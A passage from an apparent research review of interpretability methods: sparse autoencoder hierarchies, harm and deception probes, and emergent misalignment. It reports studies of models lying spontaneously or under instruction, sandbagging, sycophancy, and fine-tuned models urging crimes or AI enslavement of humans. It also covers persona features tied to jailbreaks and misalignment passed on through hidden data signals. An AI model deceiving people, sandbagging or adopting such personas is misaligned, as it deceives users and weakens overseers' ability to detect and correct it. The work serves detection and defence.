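During training, they also randomly swapped parents for their children at a rate of 5 per cent, so that the two became more interchangeable. Each of the four SAEs reconstructs the activations on its own, so the levels are alternative descriptions of the same activations. A corgi feature in the largest SAE has to include what corgis share with other dogs, whereas a corgi feature in the design by Muchane and colleagues adds only what is special to corgis.

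One tree began with a feature for references to time, which split into daily and longer timescales. The daily branch then split into "today" and "tonight", the word "day", and parts of the day such as morning. On an absorption benchmark where 1 is the best score, the largest SAE scored 0.922, compared with 0.844 for an ordinary SAE of the same size. The smallest SAEs had no advantage (0.983 and 0.988). Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a child feature can still be active when its parent is not.

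In both designs, each narrow feature has at most one parent. "Minivan", which Wang and Cottrell found under both "car" and "van", would therefore need two features or lose one parent.

### When are two features really parent and child?

Researchers often treat one feature as the parent of another if it is active whenever the other is. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test can link unrelated features. One feature was mostly active on words such as "today" and "morning", but also weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a feature for those political words looked like its child. Another feature was active on about 20 per cent of all tokens and had no recognisable meaning, yet it counted as the parent of most of the features that had a recognisable meaning.

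They also test whether both features help to represent the narrower concept. They train a probe to separate the tokens that activate the child feature from all other tokens, then measure the cosine similarity between the probe's direction and each feature's direction. The pair's score is the lower of the two similarities. If the probe for Labradors points along **d** + **l**, its similarity is about 0.71 with both a dog feature, **d**, and a child feature that adds **l**, so the pair scores about 0.71. A pair with an unrelated parent feature perpendicular to both **d** and **l** would score 0.

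As with other probes, the result depends on the contrast set. A probe that separated Labradors only from other dogs would have a similarity of 0 with "dog", so the test would wrongly reject "dog" as the parent of "Labrador".

The Tree SAE allows a child feature to be active only when its parent is, and adds up the reconstruction errors from each level, as a Matryoshka SAE does. It periodically moves inactive children to parents that are often active or have large errors. On GPT-2 Small, more of its parent-child pairs passed both tests than those found in Matryoshka or ordinary SAEs. Cao and colleagues chose the training loss to help features meet the second condition, which explains part of this advantage. The Tree SAE's feature absorption was similar to that of Matryoshka SAEs, but it left more features permanently inactive than other designs did.

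### A comparison with biological taxonomy

Luo and colleagues used a language model to judge whether parent and child features were related, which does not show whether the levels match those in a human taxonomy. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison so far in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. They trained a Matryoshka SAE on an image model's activations for iNaturalist photographs of living things. The nested dictionaries had 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 features, sizes based on the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the taxonomy.

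To find a feature's level, they took the 16 photographs that activated it most. For each pair, they found the *lowest common ancestor*, the narrowest category containing both species, and recorded its depth in the taxonomy. A kingdom has a depth of 1, a phylum 2, a class 3, an order 4 and a family 5. The feature's score is the average depth over all pairs.

Suppose there were only four photographs, of a red fox, a grey wolf, a lion and a robin. The fox and the wolf belong to the same family, so their depth is 5. The lion shares only an order with each of them, which gives 4 twice. The robin shares only a phylum with the three mammals, which gives 2 three times. The average is

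(5 + 4 + 4 + 2 + 2 + 2)/6 = 3.17.

The table gives the average for the features in each group.

| Group, by size of nested dictionary | Level it was modelled on | Average depth of features |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | kingdom (1) | 3.33 |
| 16 | phylum (2) | 2.92 |
| 69 | class (3) | 3.85 |
| 359 | order (4) | 3.86 |
| 1,536 | family (5) | 4.06 |

Pach and colleagues concluded that the SAE's hierarchy can align with the human one. The later groups are somewhat narrower, but the match is loose. The first two groups are in the wrong order. However, the first has only three features, so one unusual feature could change its average considerably. The five averages span little more than one level of the taxonomy, although the groups were meant to span four.

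The scores should not match the levels exactly. Even a feature for all plants would score above 1, because many pairs of plants also share a phylum or a class. Its exact score would depend on which species the dataset contains. Pach and colleagues did not report the same measure for an ordinary SAE, so there is no baseline. Using only the 16 strongest activations could also make a broad feature look narrow.

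An average can also hide a mixture. If eight of the 16 photographs showed red foxes and eight showed a single species of oak, 56 of the 120 pairs would match at the level of species (depth 7) and the other 64 would not share a kingdom (depth 0). The average would be about 3.3, which would wrongly suggest a feature for a group between a class and an order. Reporting the spread of depths along with the average would reveal the mixture.

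### Six designs compared

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) tested six SAE designs on the activations that pictures produced in three models: CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions; DINOv2; and Gemma-4 E2B, a Google model that accepts pictures and text. Each SAE had about 6,100 features.

Most of the designs don't specify which features are parents of which, so the researchers inferred this. They counted one feature as the parent of another if it was active in at least about 90 per cent of the cases where the other was, giving more weight to cases where the other was strongly active. They then removed small isolated groups and features with too many children. The table gives averages over three training runs on CLIP.

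| Design | Greatest depth | Features at depth 3 or below |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 3.67 | 80 |
| Separate groups of features, not nested | 2.67 | 3 |
| Nested dictionary sizes | 3.00 | 2 |
| Nested sparsity limits | 5.67 | 1,147 |
| Small SAE for each parent (Muchane and colleagues) | 2.00 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | no hierarchy | none |

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) presents the last design, which reconstructs the activations in steps, each reconstructing what the previous steps left over. Related features were therefore rarely active together, so the method for finding parent features had no features to link.

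Only the SAE with nested sparsity limits had many features below the second level. By the researchers' measure, its features became clearly more specific between the first and second levels but changed little after that, so its greater depth does not mean it found five or six distinct levels of category. About 1,700 of its roughly 3,300 linked features also had a sibling active on largely the same pictures, so some of the lower branches may be near-duplicates.

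The SAE with nested dictionary sizes did worse than its spelling results might suggest. Most of its features were abstract, and child features were more specific than their parents no more often than expected by chance, so avoiding absorption is not enough to produce clear levels. The ordinary SAE already had many sensible parent-child pairs, so some hierarchy appears without special training.

The 90 per cent rule could also hide some of the damage from absorption. If a dog feature is inactive on most Labradors, the rule does not link it to the Labrador feature. The hierarchy is then smaller, but the quality scores of the remaining pairs do not fall. Cao and colleagues' examples also suggest that some pairs that pass the rule may be unrelated.

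### When a narrow feature weakens a broad one

Grandien and colleagues also found a milder form of absorption, called *soft absorption*, in which the broad feature stays active but weakens as the narrow one strengthens.

A small change to the earlier example shows how this could happen. Suppose the activations for a Labrador are **d** + *s***l**, where *s* is larger for more typical Labradors, and the Labrador feature's direction is 0.6**d** + 0.8**l**. To reconstruct the **l** part, this feature needs an activation of *s*/0.8 = 1.25*s*. This activation also supplies 0.75*s* of **d**, so the dog feature needs to supply only the remaining 1 − 0.75*s*.

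| How typical the Labrador is (*s*) | Labrador feature | Dog feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 1.0 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

The dog feature is active in both cases, so a test that checks only whether it is active would find no problem. But a researcher who ignored activations below 0.5 would conclude that the feature does not respond to typical Labradors. Pictures of typical Labradors would also be missing from the feature's strongest examples.

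To detect this, Grandien and colleagues measured the correlation between each parent's activation and that of its most active child. The average correlation was positive for every design that produced a hierarchy, but each design had many groups with a negative correlation. The design by Muchane and colleagues forces parents and children to be active together, but it also showed soft absorption. A narrow feature can sometimes be stronger for a good reason, such as when a picture clearly shows an egg but not whether it came from a chicken. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent activations might be more useful than a sparser one without meaningful structure.

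### Hierarchies that don't match human categories

In the same comparison, the hierarchy that Muchane and colleagues' design imposed was almost meaningless. The images that activated a narrow feature were often about as similar to each other as random images, and the narrow features were usually less specific than their parents. One parent responded to scenes of the environment and pollution, but its children had no clear connection to that subject.

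By contrast, Muchane and colleagues found sensible examples in text, perhaps partly because their experiments were larger. Some of their text SAEs had about 16,000 parents, with 32 active at a time. The version for pictures also had 32 active at a time but only 361 parents, so each parent was active on about 9 per cent of inputs on average. The inputs that activate such a broad parent may have little in common for its children to refine. Grandien and colleagues tested only pictures, even with Gemma, so their result does not show that the design fails on language.

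The model that supplies the activations also affects the hierarchy. In CLIP, the SAE with nested sparsity limits had a feature for "pool", with swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables below it. Swimming pools and billiard tables don't look alike, but captions use the same word for both. A label set based on WordNet would have no single category for this feature, even though it has an obvious English name. In another tree, angels came under birds, probably because of their wings, and eggs came under chickens.

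Grandien and colleagues measured a feature's specificity by how similar its pictures were in a model's image embeddings. When they checked this measure against pairs of categories in ImageNet's hierarchy, the narrower category had the more similar pictures in 94 per cent of pairs. Pach and colleagues, who introduced the underlying score, had asked 71 people which of two sets of pictures looked more alike. People agreed with the score 79 per cent of the time overall, but only 56 per cent of the time when the two sets had close scores. The measure is therefore better at separating "animal" from "Labrador" than at ordering two neighbouring levels. Similar-looking pictures also need not belong to a category that people would recognise.

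## Does a single label for harm or for deception hide distinctions that matter?

Safety researchers often train a single probe for "harmful" or "deceptive", although each word covers very different things. Racial abuse and market manipulation are both harmful, and a model can deceive someone by inventing a fact or by leaving one out. Several recent experiments compared broad and narrow safety labels, so they address the question more directly than experiments on dog breeds or spelling. However, none of them varied only the category level, so identifying its effect still requires some inference.

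### Fifty-five harms and one direction

CatQA, a collection of harmful questions, has 11 categories with five subcategories each. Economic harm, for example, includes employment scams and market manipulation. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate linear probe for each of the 55 subcategories, using activations from Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained each probe to separate ten prompts about one narrow harm from ten harmless prompts in Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. Average accuracy on test data was 90 per cent.

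The researchers then measured how much the 55 directions differed by calculating their *effective rank*. A standard calculation finds the direction that accounts for as much as possible of the probe vectors' total squared length, then the best direction perpendicular to it, and so on. The effective rank is the number of these directions needed to reach a chosen share of the total, in this case 95 per cent. If the 55 vectors were equally long and all perpendicular to one another, the effective rank would be 53. The researchers found an effective rank of 1 in every layer except one.

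The 55 probes for the narrow labels therefore seem to point in almost the same direction, but each could still have a part of its own almost a quarter as long as the part it shares with the others. If a probe vector has length 1 and 95 per cent of its squared length lies along the shared direction, the rest of the vector has length √0.05, or about 0.22.

Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes were still right about 87 per cent of the time, so more than one direction separates these harmful prompts from harmless ones. But they also pointed mostly in a shared direction, so they had apparently detected a second general difference between harmful and harmless prompts rather than what distinguishes each kind of harm.

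The probes did not reproduce CatQA's 11 broader categories either. When the researchers grouped the 55 vectors by similarity, the groups matched those categories no better than chance. The probes were also hard to tell apart by the words that activated them. The "weapon" probe in one layer and the "data theft" probe in another shared nine of their ten highest-scoring words, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the".

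### What remains after removing general harm

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied WordNet categories in Gemma, looked for the distinctions more directly in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*. They built 100 pairs of prompts for each of CatQA's 11 broader categories. The two prompts in a pair had a similar topic and sentence form, but only one had a harmful aim. In one pair, the user wants to grow illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor operation in the harmful prompt, and heirloom tomatoes in the harmless one. The researchers kept a pair only if the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one.

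For each category, they subtracted the average activations of the harmless prompts from those of the harmful ones to get a vector **v**. A further 100 pairs, drawn from all the categories, gave a general harm vector **g**. They then removed from each category's vector whatever lay along the general one:

**r** = **v** − (**v** · **ĝ**)**ĝ**,

where **ĝ** is **g** rescaled to length 1. They call **r** the *category residual*. For example, if **g** is (3, 4) and **v** is (5, 5), then **ĝ** is (0.6, 0.8) and **v** · **ĝ** is 7. Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) from **v** leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to **g**. This resembles the difference between a "dog" vector and an "animal" vector, except that here the right angle comes from the calculation and is not a finding about the model.

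The researchers tested what the residuals do by adding them to activations for ordinary Alpaca instructions. In one test, they asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm and counted how often its answer changed from "No" to "Certainly". In the other, they gave the model the instruction itself and counted how often it refused.

The residuals for hate and for adult content raised harm judgements most in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects. The other five, including malware and "fraud and deception", had little or no effect. By this test, some categories have a harmful component of their own, while others are mostly general harm combined with a particular subject.

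The table shows how closely the models agreed on the order of the 11 categories. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

| Models | Rank correlation for harm judgements | Rank correlation for refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Gemma and Qwen | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Llama and Qwen | 0.89 | 0.59 |

The models therefore agreed closely on which residuals made an instruction seem harmful, but less on which ones led to refusals. In the clearest example, Qwen's hate residual raised harm judgements by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals only 1.0 per cent of the time, while its residual for illegal activity raised them by just 5.1 points but caused refusals 7.1 per cent of the time. A single harm score would not show that a model can judge something harmful and still answer it.

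This example is a small exception. Within each model, the residuals that raised harm judgements more also tended to cause more refusals (rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.94). The test used only about 100 instructions, so the difference for Qwen is between about one refusal and about seven, although a second set of 100 gave similar results overall.

A residual is also less separate from general harm than the formula suggests. Adding a residual at a single layer usually moved the activations in later layers towards the general harm vector, and moved them further than adding a random direction did. Some of the hate residual's effect could therefore come from general harm.

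The residuals probably also depend on the list of categories. Several of CatQA's categories concern crime or money, so the general vector may already contain much of what fraud, malware and economic harm have in common. Hate and adult content are less like the other categories, so more of them would remain in their residuals. This is an inference, but it would help explain why the rankings were so similar across three models with the same list. A list with five categories of hate and one of fraud might produce a different ranking.

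### How much do the contrast sets explain?

One study seems to show that narrow labels for harm are nearly redundant, while the other seems to show that some of them matter. Neither study has a better list of harms, because the 55 narrow harms are the subcategories of the 11 broader categories. The studies differ in many other ways.

| | Probes for 55 harms | Residuals for 11 categories |
|---|---|---|
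| Harmful prompts per label | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | general instructions | one match for each harmful prompt |
| Activations | one part of each layer (attention), all tokens | each layer's full output, last token of the instruction |
| Direction | weights of a trained classifier | difference between two averages |
| Main measurement | how much the directions have in common | what happens when the rest is added |

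The teams' different harmless prompts may explain part of their disagreement, though this is an inference, because neither team tried both kinds. When the harmless prompts are very different from the harmful ones, each category's vector includes everything the harmful categories share, as in the comparison of Labradors with random photographs. In Shah and colleagues' probes, that could include general harm, but also any other difference between CatQA's questions and Alpaca's instructions, such as their wording.

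One of CatQA's 11 categories is tailored financial advice, which includes tax planning and retirement planning. Five of the 55 probes, or 9 per cent, belong to this category. If all the vectors were equally long and these five were perpendicular to the shared direction, at least 9 per cent of the total squared length would lie outside that direction. The actual figure was 5 per cent or less, so the shared direction must cover financial advice to a large extent. Some of the financial questions may ask for something improper, but a direction that fits both tax planning and racial hate may well represent a style of question as well as harm.

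Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) show in *False Sense of Security* that probes can make this mistake. They trained a probe on activations from the same Llama model to separate harmful requests from Alpaca's instructions, and it was right 99.5 per cent of the time on similar data. They then had a language model replace the harmful content but keep the form of each sentence, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probe classified only 20.6 per cent of these harmless requests correctly and labelled the rest harmful. When the researchers changed the form of the harmless requests too, accuracy recovered to 96.0 per cent.

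Wang and colleagues used different harmful prompts and trained on different activations, so their result doesn't prove that the 55 probes had the same fault. But Shah and colleagues list some similar mistakes, including a high score for the word "weapon" in a sentence about a chef's kitchen tools. The matched pairs from KAIST should reduce the problem, because the requests in each pair are worded alike, such as one for help growing tomatoes and one for help growing cannabis.

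The measurements also treat length differently, which makes the two results compatible. Effective rank depends on how long the category-specific parts are, whereas the KAIST team rescaled every residual before adding it. The team set each residual's length to 0.25 times that of the general harm vector in Gemma and Llama, and to 0.6 times in Qwen, where 0.25 had little effect. In the example above, **g** has length 5 and the residual has length 1, so rescaling would lengthen the residual to 1.25 or 3. The category-specific part can therefore be a small share of a harm vector and still have a large effect after researchers enlarge it.

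A model could therefore have a large general component of harm and smaller components for particular kinds. Other work supports both. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that parameters identified from one kind of harm also contributed to harmful responses of other kinds. *HarmThoughts* (2026) reports that narrower categories of harmful behaviour in models' written reasoning had distinct directions in four models. To isolate the effect of category level, researchers could label the same CatQA questions as "harm", by category and by subcategory, and use matched harmless prompts throughout.

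### One deception probe or sixteen

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) compared broad and narrow labels for deception in a single experiment. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, they trained probes on activations from Gemma 2 9B to detect 16 types of deception, including white lies, evasion, concealment, forgery and overt lies.

The researchers trained each probe to distinguish the model's activations after an honest instruction from its activations after a dishonest one. For white lies, the honest instruction was to answer plainly even if the truth was mildly negative, and the dishonest one was to spare people's feelings. For a generic probe, the instructions were to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person. After each instruction, the researchers inserted the same simple statement of fact as the model's response and recorded the activations. They left out the last five tokens so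 that the probe would get little information about whether the statement was true.

The researchers tested these probes on ten datasets of longer responses that the model had written itself. In some, the model played a role that gave it a reason to lie, and in others it deliberately did badly on a test of its abilities. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one (0.5 for guessing), and averaged it over the datasets.

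| Probe | How the researchers chose it | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | fixed in advance | 0.689 |
| Best single probe | on samples held back from three of the datasets | 0.721 |
| Best type-specific probe for each dataset | on the test data itself | 0.797 |

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should decide which kinds of deception worry them most and use matching probes, instead of looking for a universal detector. They describe the figure of 0.797 as a ceiling because they picked the best probe after seeing the results, which overstates the performance an organisation could expect.

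Picking a winner this way can produce an apparent gain even if all the probes are equally good. Suppose 16 probes have the same true AUC, but each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. On average, the highest-scoring probe would look about 0.05 better than it is. The real errors are partly shared, because every probe scores the same responses, so the effect would usually be smaller. But one dataset had only 54 responses, so its errors could be larger. The best single probe did not have the same advantage, because the researchers chose it on separate samples.

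About 30 per cent of the total gain over the generic probe also came from one dataset, in which the model was under pressure to lie about facts it knew. On that dataset, the generic probe had an AUC of 0.374, worse than guessing, while the probe for dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697. Reversing the generic probe's scores would have given 0.626, but nobody would know to do that without labelled examples.

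One of the generic probe's mistakes suggests a distinction that its label didn't capture. The model was playing a Boeing spokesperson, with instructions to protect the company's reputation, and truthfully answered a question about a safety problem. The generic probe classified the answer as deceptive, while the overt-lie probe classified it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the generic probe may respond to the model breaking from its assigned role, and the overt-lie probe more to whether the statement is correct.

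They ran two checks on the advantage of narrow labels. In the first, they picked the type-specific probe that did best on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first again in 45 per cent of cases, compared with about 6 per cent expected by chance, so the differences between probes are partly real. The rankings were least stable on datasets where all the probes did badly. One of these, in which the model repeats an earlier lie, had the second-largest gain.

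The second check used artificial data in which the researchers knew the type of deception in advance, which is closer to how an organisation would use the probes. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 types and beat the generic probe for 12. If the rankings were random, the matching probe would reach the top three for about three types. Choosing a probe by its label is therefore better than choosing at random, but for half the types, at least three other probes did better than the matching one.

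A label may fail in this way because the 16 labels don't mark 16 separate things in the model. When Natarajan and colleagues grouped the deception probes by how similarly they scored the same responses, the probes fell into three groups, with one left over. The group with the most similar scores contained white lies, exaggeration, evasion, tricks, false alarms and forgery. The leftover probe was "counterfeit", whose instruction was to make up fake sources or evidence. The "forgery" instruction was to fabricate details or evidence. A person would probably group those two together, but the forgery probe's scores were more like those of the white lies probe.

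The choice of instructions explained about 71 per cent of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes, far more than the layer or the facts used in training. But the instructions also differed in wording and style, so that figure doesn't measure the effect of category level. An instruction about "forgery" might work better than one about "deception" because it is narrower or because it is better worded.

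### A broad label with varied examples

Other broad probes may work even when one generic probe does poorly. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama-3.3-70B in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes to separate true statements from false ones about definitions, facts, logic and fiction, and right conduct from wrong. A probe trained on one of these five types usually worked on the others. But on *sycophantic* lies, where the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise, the AUC was only about 0.55.

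One probe trained on all the types together, including sycophantic lies, did well on every type. The activations therefore contained a general direction, but training on a narrow set of examples had not found it. Natarajan and colleagues' generic probe could have missed a general direction for the same reason. They compared 16 separate probes but did not train a single probe on all 16 types. Doing so would show whether the advantage comes from narrow labels or just from more varied examples.

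Ying and colleagues also found narrower directions. They repeatedly removed the directions that worked for all or several types of falsehood, then trained new probes on what remained. Each new probe still identified the type of falsehood it was trained on but performed close to chance on others. The same activations therefore contain directions at several levels of generality, much as the studies of harm suggest.

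The narrow directions were also more useful for steering. In a smaller Llama model, most of them slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while the general direction slightly reduced it. But the test favoured the narrow directions, because most of them came from data about facts, while the general one was also fitted to sycophancy data. A broad probe that detects deception well may therefore not be a good tool for preventing it.

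How well one label covers different cases can change during a model's training. Probes for ordinary truth had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies before Llama-3.3-70B was trained as a chat assistant, and 0.62 afterwards.

 A probe that partly covers sycophancy in one version of a model may therefore miss it in the next.

### Deception without an instruction

Natarajan and colleagues' probes were trained on instructions to deceive, but a model in ordinary use would usually deceive people without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two situations in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the instructed cases, the prompt told the model to answer honestly, to fabricate or to omit something. In the spontaneous cases, it only gave the model a reason to deceive. One prompt put the model in charge of a factory's safety logs. A machine guard had failed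 and a worker was injured, and reporting the incident would bring heavy fines. The user then asked whether a guard failure had caused an injury.

The directions for spontaneous and instructed deception overlapped considerably but were far from identical. Their cosine similarity was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated directions. The table shows how well probes for deception in general worked in each situation. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on deceptive responses and accuracy on honest ones.

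| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 100% |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 98% |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 93% |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 89% |

Probes trained on spontaneous deception did almost as well on instructed deception as probes trained on instructed cases, but transfer in the other direction was weaker. The 89 per cent in the last row also comes from the best combination of layer and token position. An earlier layer with the same token positions gave 50 per cent, no better than guessing. A developer would need some spontaneous examples to know which layer to choose.

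The gap was much larger with narrower labels. Luikham trained another probe to classify responses as fabrication, omission or honesty. When trained on instructed cases, the probe correctly identified only 16 per cent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 per cent of spontaneous omissions, although it recognised nearly all the honest responses. When trained on spontaneous cases, it identified 93 per cent of the fabrications and 77 per cent of the omissions.

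The study doesn't show that narrower labels always transfer badly, since it covered only one model and two types of deception. The general probe that scored 89 per cent was also trained on the last token of the prompt, while the narrower one was trained on the response. In addition, a language model labelled the spontaneous responses, and it sometimes labelled a response as only fabrication or only omission when the response contained both.

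A model can fabricate with or without an instruction, so spontaneous deception is a separate category that overlaps with fabrication and omission, not a narrower one within them. A developer who replaces the label "deception" with "fabrication" but still uses only instructed examples has made the label more specific without covering spontaneous cases.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, found an even larger gap. A lie detector was nearly perfect on instructed deception but close to chance on spontaneous deception, although many of the lies it missed were subtle. People see some statements as clearer lies than others, so some of those responses may be borderline cases rather than clear detector failures.

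### What finer labels cost

Narrow labels can reveal a type of deception that a generic probe misses, or a kind of harm that a model recognises but does not refuse, but they need more data. The KAIST team used 1,200 pairs of prompts for 11 categories and the general vector. At 100 pairs each, CatQA's 55 subcategories would need 5,500 pairs, and the researchers would have to match every pair and check the model's response to both prompts. If the number of examples is fixed, each narrow probe has only a fraction of the examples available to a broad one.

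Natarajan and colleagues' method takes less work, because a new type needs only a new pair of instructions and can reuse the same 200 or so facts. But this method leaves out the examples that matter most, those similar to the ones the probe will be tested on. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of each test dataset, the AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The information was in the activations, but the other probes had not been trained on similar examples. Such examples can be hard to get. Luikham, for example, had planned to study misleading but technically true statements as a third type, but had difficulty getting the model to produce them spontaneously.

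Running many probes together also produces more false alarms. If each of 16 probes wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest responses, and their mistakes are independent, about 15 per cent of honest responses will trigger at least one probe. To keep the total at 1 per cent, each probe could flag only about 0.06 per cent of honest responses, and such a strict cutoff would miss more deception. Probes that make similar mistakes would add fewer false alarms but would also catch less additional deception.

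A reasonable compromise is to train one broad probe on as many types of deception as possible and add narrow probes for the few types that matter most in a particular use. The broad probe would give some protection if the developer has misjudged which types matter most. Ying and colleagues recommend making the training data as varied as possible, but warn that a broadly trained detector may still miss a new type of deception.

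## Can a feature that matters for safety be broader than every label, or have no name at all?

Researchers who train probes for harm or deception know what kind of behaviour they are looking for, but a missing label could do more damage if they were looking for the wrong kind of category. The best-studied example is *emergent misalignment*, in which a language model learns one narrow fault and then behaves badly in many unrelated situations. The experiments on it did not vary the level of labels, so any conclusion about labels is partly inference.

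### A narrow fault with broad effects

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small dataset.) The answers contained only code, with no comment on its flaws. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on similar requests. It also gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time to eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers recommended crimes or said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

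The rate reached about 50 per cent with the newer GPT-4.1 and was close to zero in weaker models. It also depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that the same group found a rate of only 6 per cent on a wider set of 48 questions.

In one control experiment, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Training on these examples did not produce similar misbehaviour. The label "insecure code" fits both datasets, so it cannot explain why only one had the broad effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent of the assistant made the difference. But this result does not hold in every model. When Nadaf fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on each dataset, the model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time after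 the insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after the educational version.

### How OpenAI found a persona feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked inside GPT-4o for the cause. They fine-tuned copies of the model on insecure code and on obviously bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They also trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the original model, before it became a chat assistant.

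They then ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misbehaviour, and calculated for each feature

change = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before.

The researchers steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features with the largest increases and kept the 40 that caused the most misbehaviour. They then adjusted the steering strength for these 40 so that no more than 10 per cent of answers were incoherent, and selected the ten strongest.

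The most effective of the ten features was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. It was also very active on prompts that try to get round a model's rules by asking it to play a character who has no rules. Its activation distinguished these prompts from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.96, and from other attempts to get round the rules with an AUC of 0.93. Adding the feature's direction to the original model caused misbehaviour, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them misbehave less. The change in its activation separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

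Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o had learned to represent such characters from ordinary text, and that fine-tuning made one of them more active because that character made the bad answers more likely. To test part of this, they steered the original model with the feature and measured how well it predicted the training answers. Its predictions improved on all the bad-advice datasets but got worse on almost all the good-advice ones. The persona therefore helps the model with the narrow task, but it also causes other behaviour.

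### Would labels for insecure code have found it?

A label set built around the narrow fault, listing security flaws such as a missing permission check, would probably have missed this feature. Neuron naming would find little overlap between these labels and a feature that is most active on quotations. A probe trained to separate insecure from secure code in the original model would use whatever distinguishes the two, which might not include the character of the person writing the code. Wang and colleagues did not run either test, but they make the related point that people would describe the training task and its broad effect in different words.

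Labels broader than "insecure code", such as "programming error" and "software", would not have solved the problem because they are still about programs. The persona feature affects a wide range of behaviour, but it belongs to a taxonomy of speakers rather than of what they write, so it is not a broader category that contains insecure code.

Human labels can work if somebody thinks to label the speaker's character while holding the topic constant. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write an answer and then read it twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as careful. The answer was identical both times, so the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four subject areas and kept four dimensions for each. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, the four sets of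 dimensions overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random directions. But Nadaf already knew of the persona explanation, so the result does not show that someone would have chosen this contrast without it.

Labels organised by topic have a similar weakness. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They also searched a million web documents, sorted into 24 topics, for those that most activated the features they found. For some features related to sarcasm or to getting round restrictions, the top 1,000 documents shared a tone or purpose but not a subject, and no topic accounted for more than 10 per cent of them.

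Choosing features by their written explanations can also miss ones that matter for safety. Vetter and colleagues used such explanations to choose about 30 promising features per model from those that had changed most. They acknowledge that this may overlook features whose explanations do not sound related to misalignment. One effective feature in Gemma 2 was named "polite uncertainty markers", and few people would put politeness on a list of safety labels. Strengthening this feature in a model trained on bad medical advice cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.5 to 1.25 per cent.

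The explanations were still useful for choosing features. The researchers also steered three of the models with 50 features each, picked at random from the same group that had changed most. The highest rate of misaligned answers for each random feature averaged between 0.06 and 0.20 per cent, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 per cent for the features chosen by explanation. An average of 0.06 per cent over 50 features means that none of them exceeded 3 per cent. A sample of 50 could miss a few effective features, but probably not a large number of them.

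Wang and colleagues relied less on names, because they steered with all 1,000 candidates before interpreting any. One of their ten strongest features was one they could describe only as miscellaneous fiction and narration. A researcher who first filtered the list for dangerous-sounding names would probably have discarded it. Of these results, this feature comes closest to being an important feature with no name.

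Training data can also lack a usable label. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, had it generate number sequences, and removed those containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned, even though an annotator would see only numbers. The trained model might still have a feature that people can name, so this shows a gap in labels for data rather than a nameless feature.

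### Do models prefer the general solution?

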